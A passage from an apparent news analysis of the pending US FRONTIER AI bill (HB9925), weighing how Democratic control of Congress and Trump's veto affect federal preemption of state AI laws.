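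Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and thought the House might vote in December on a package that included it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office in January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Democrats won the November midterm elections and will control Congress from January. They have mostly resisted overriding the laws of states such as California, Illinois and New York, so the concession that Cimino called politically necessary in October may soon be much less necessary. A company would therefore have good reason to wait a few weeks if it wanted a stronger law, or to hurry if it wanted preemption.

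Advocates who prefer to wait are taking a risk too. Trump will still be president, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI down as coming from "negative forces". Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto on their own. They may therefore have to offer Republicans something in return for a strong bill, and many Republicans have asked for preemption.
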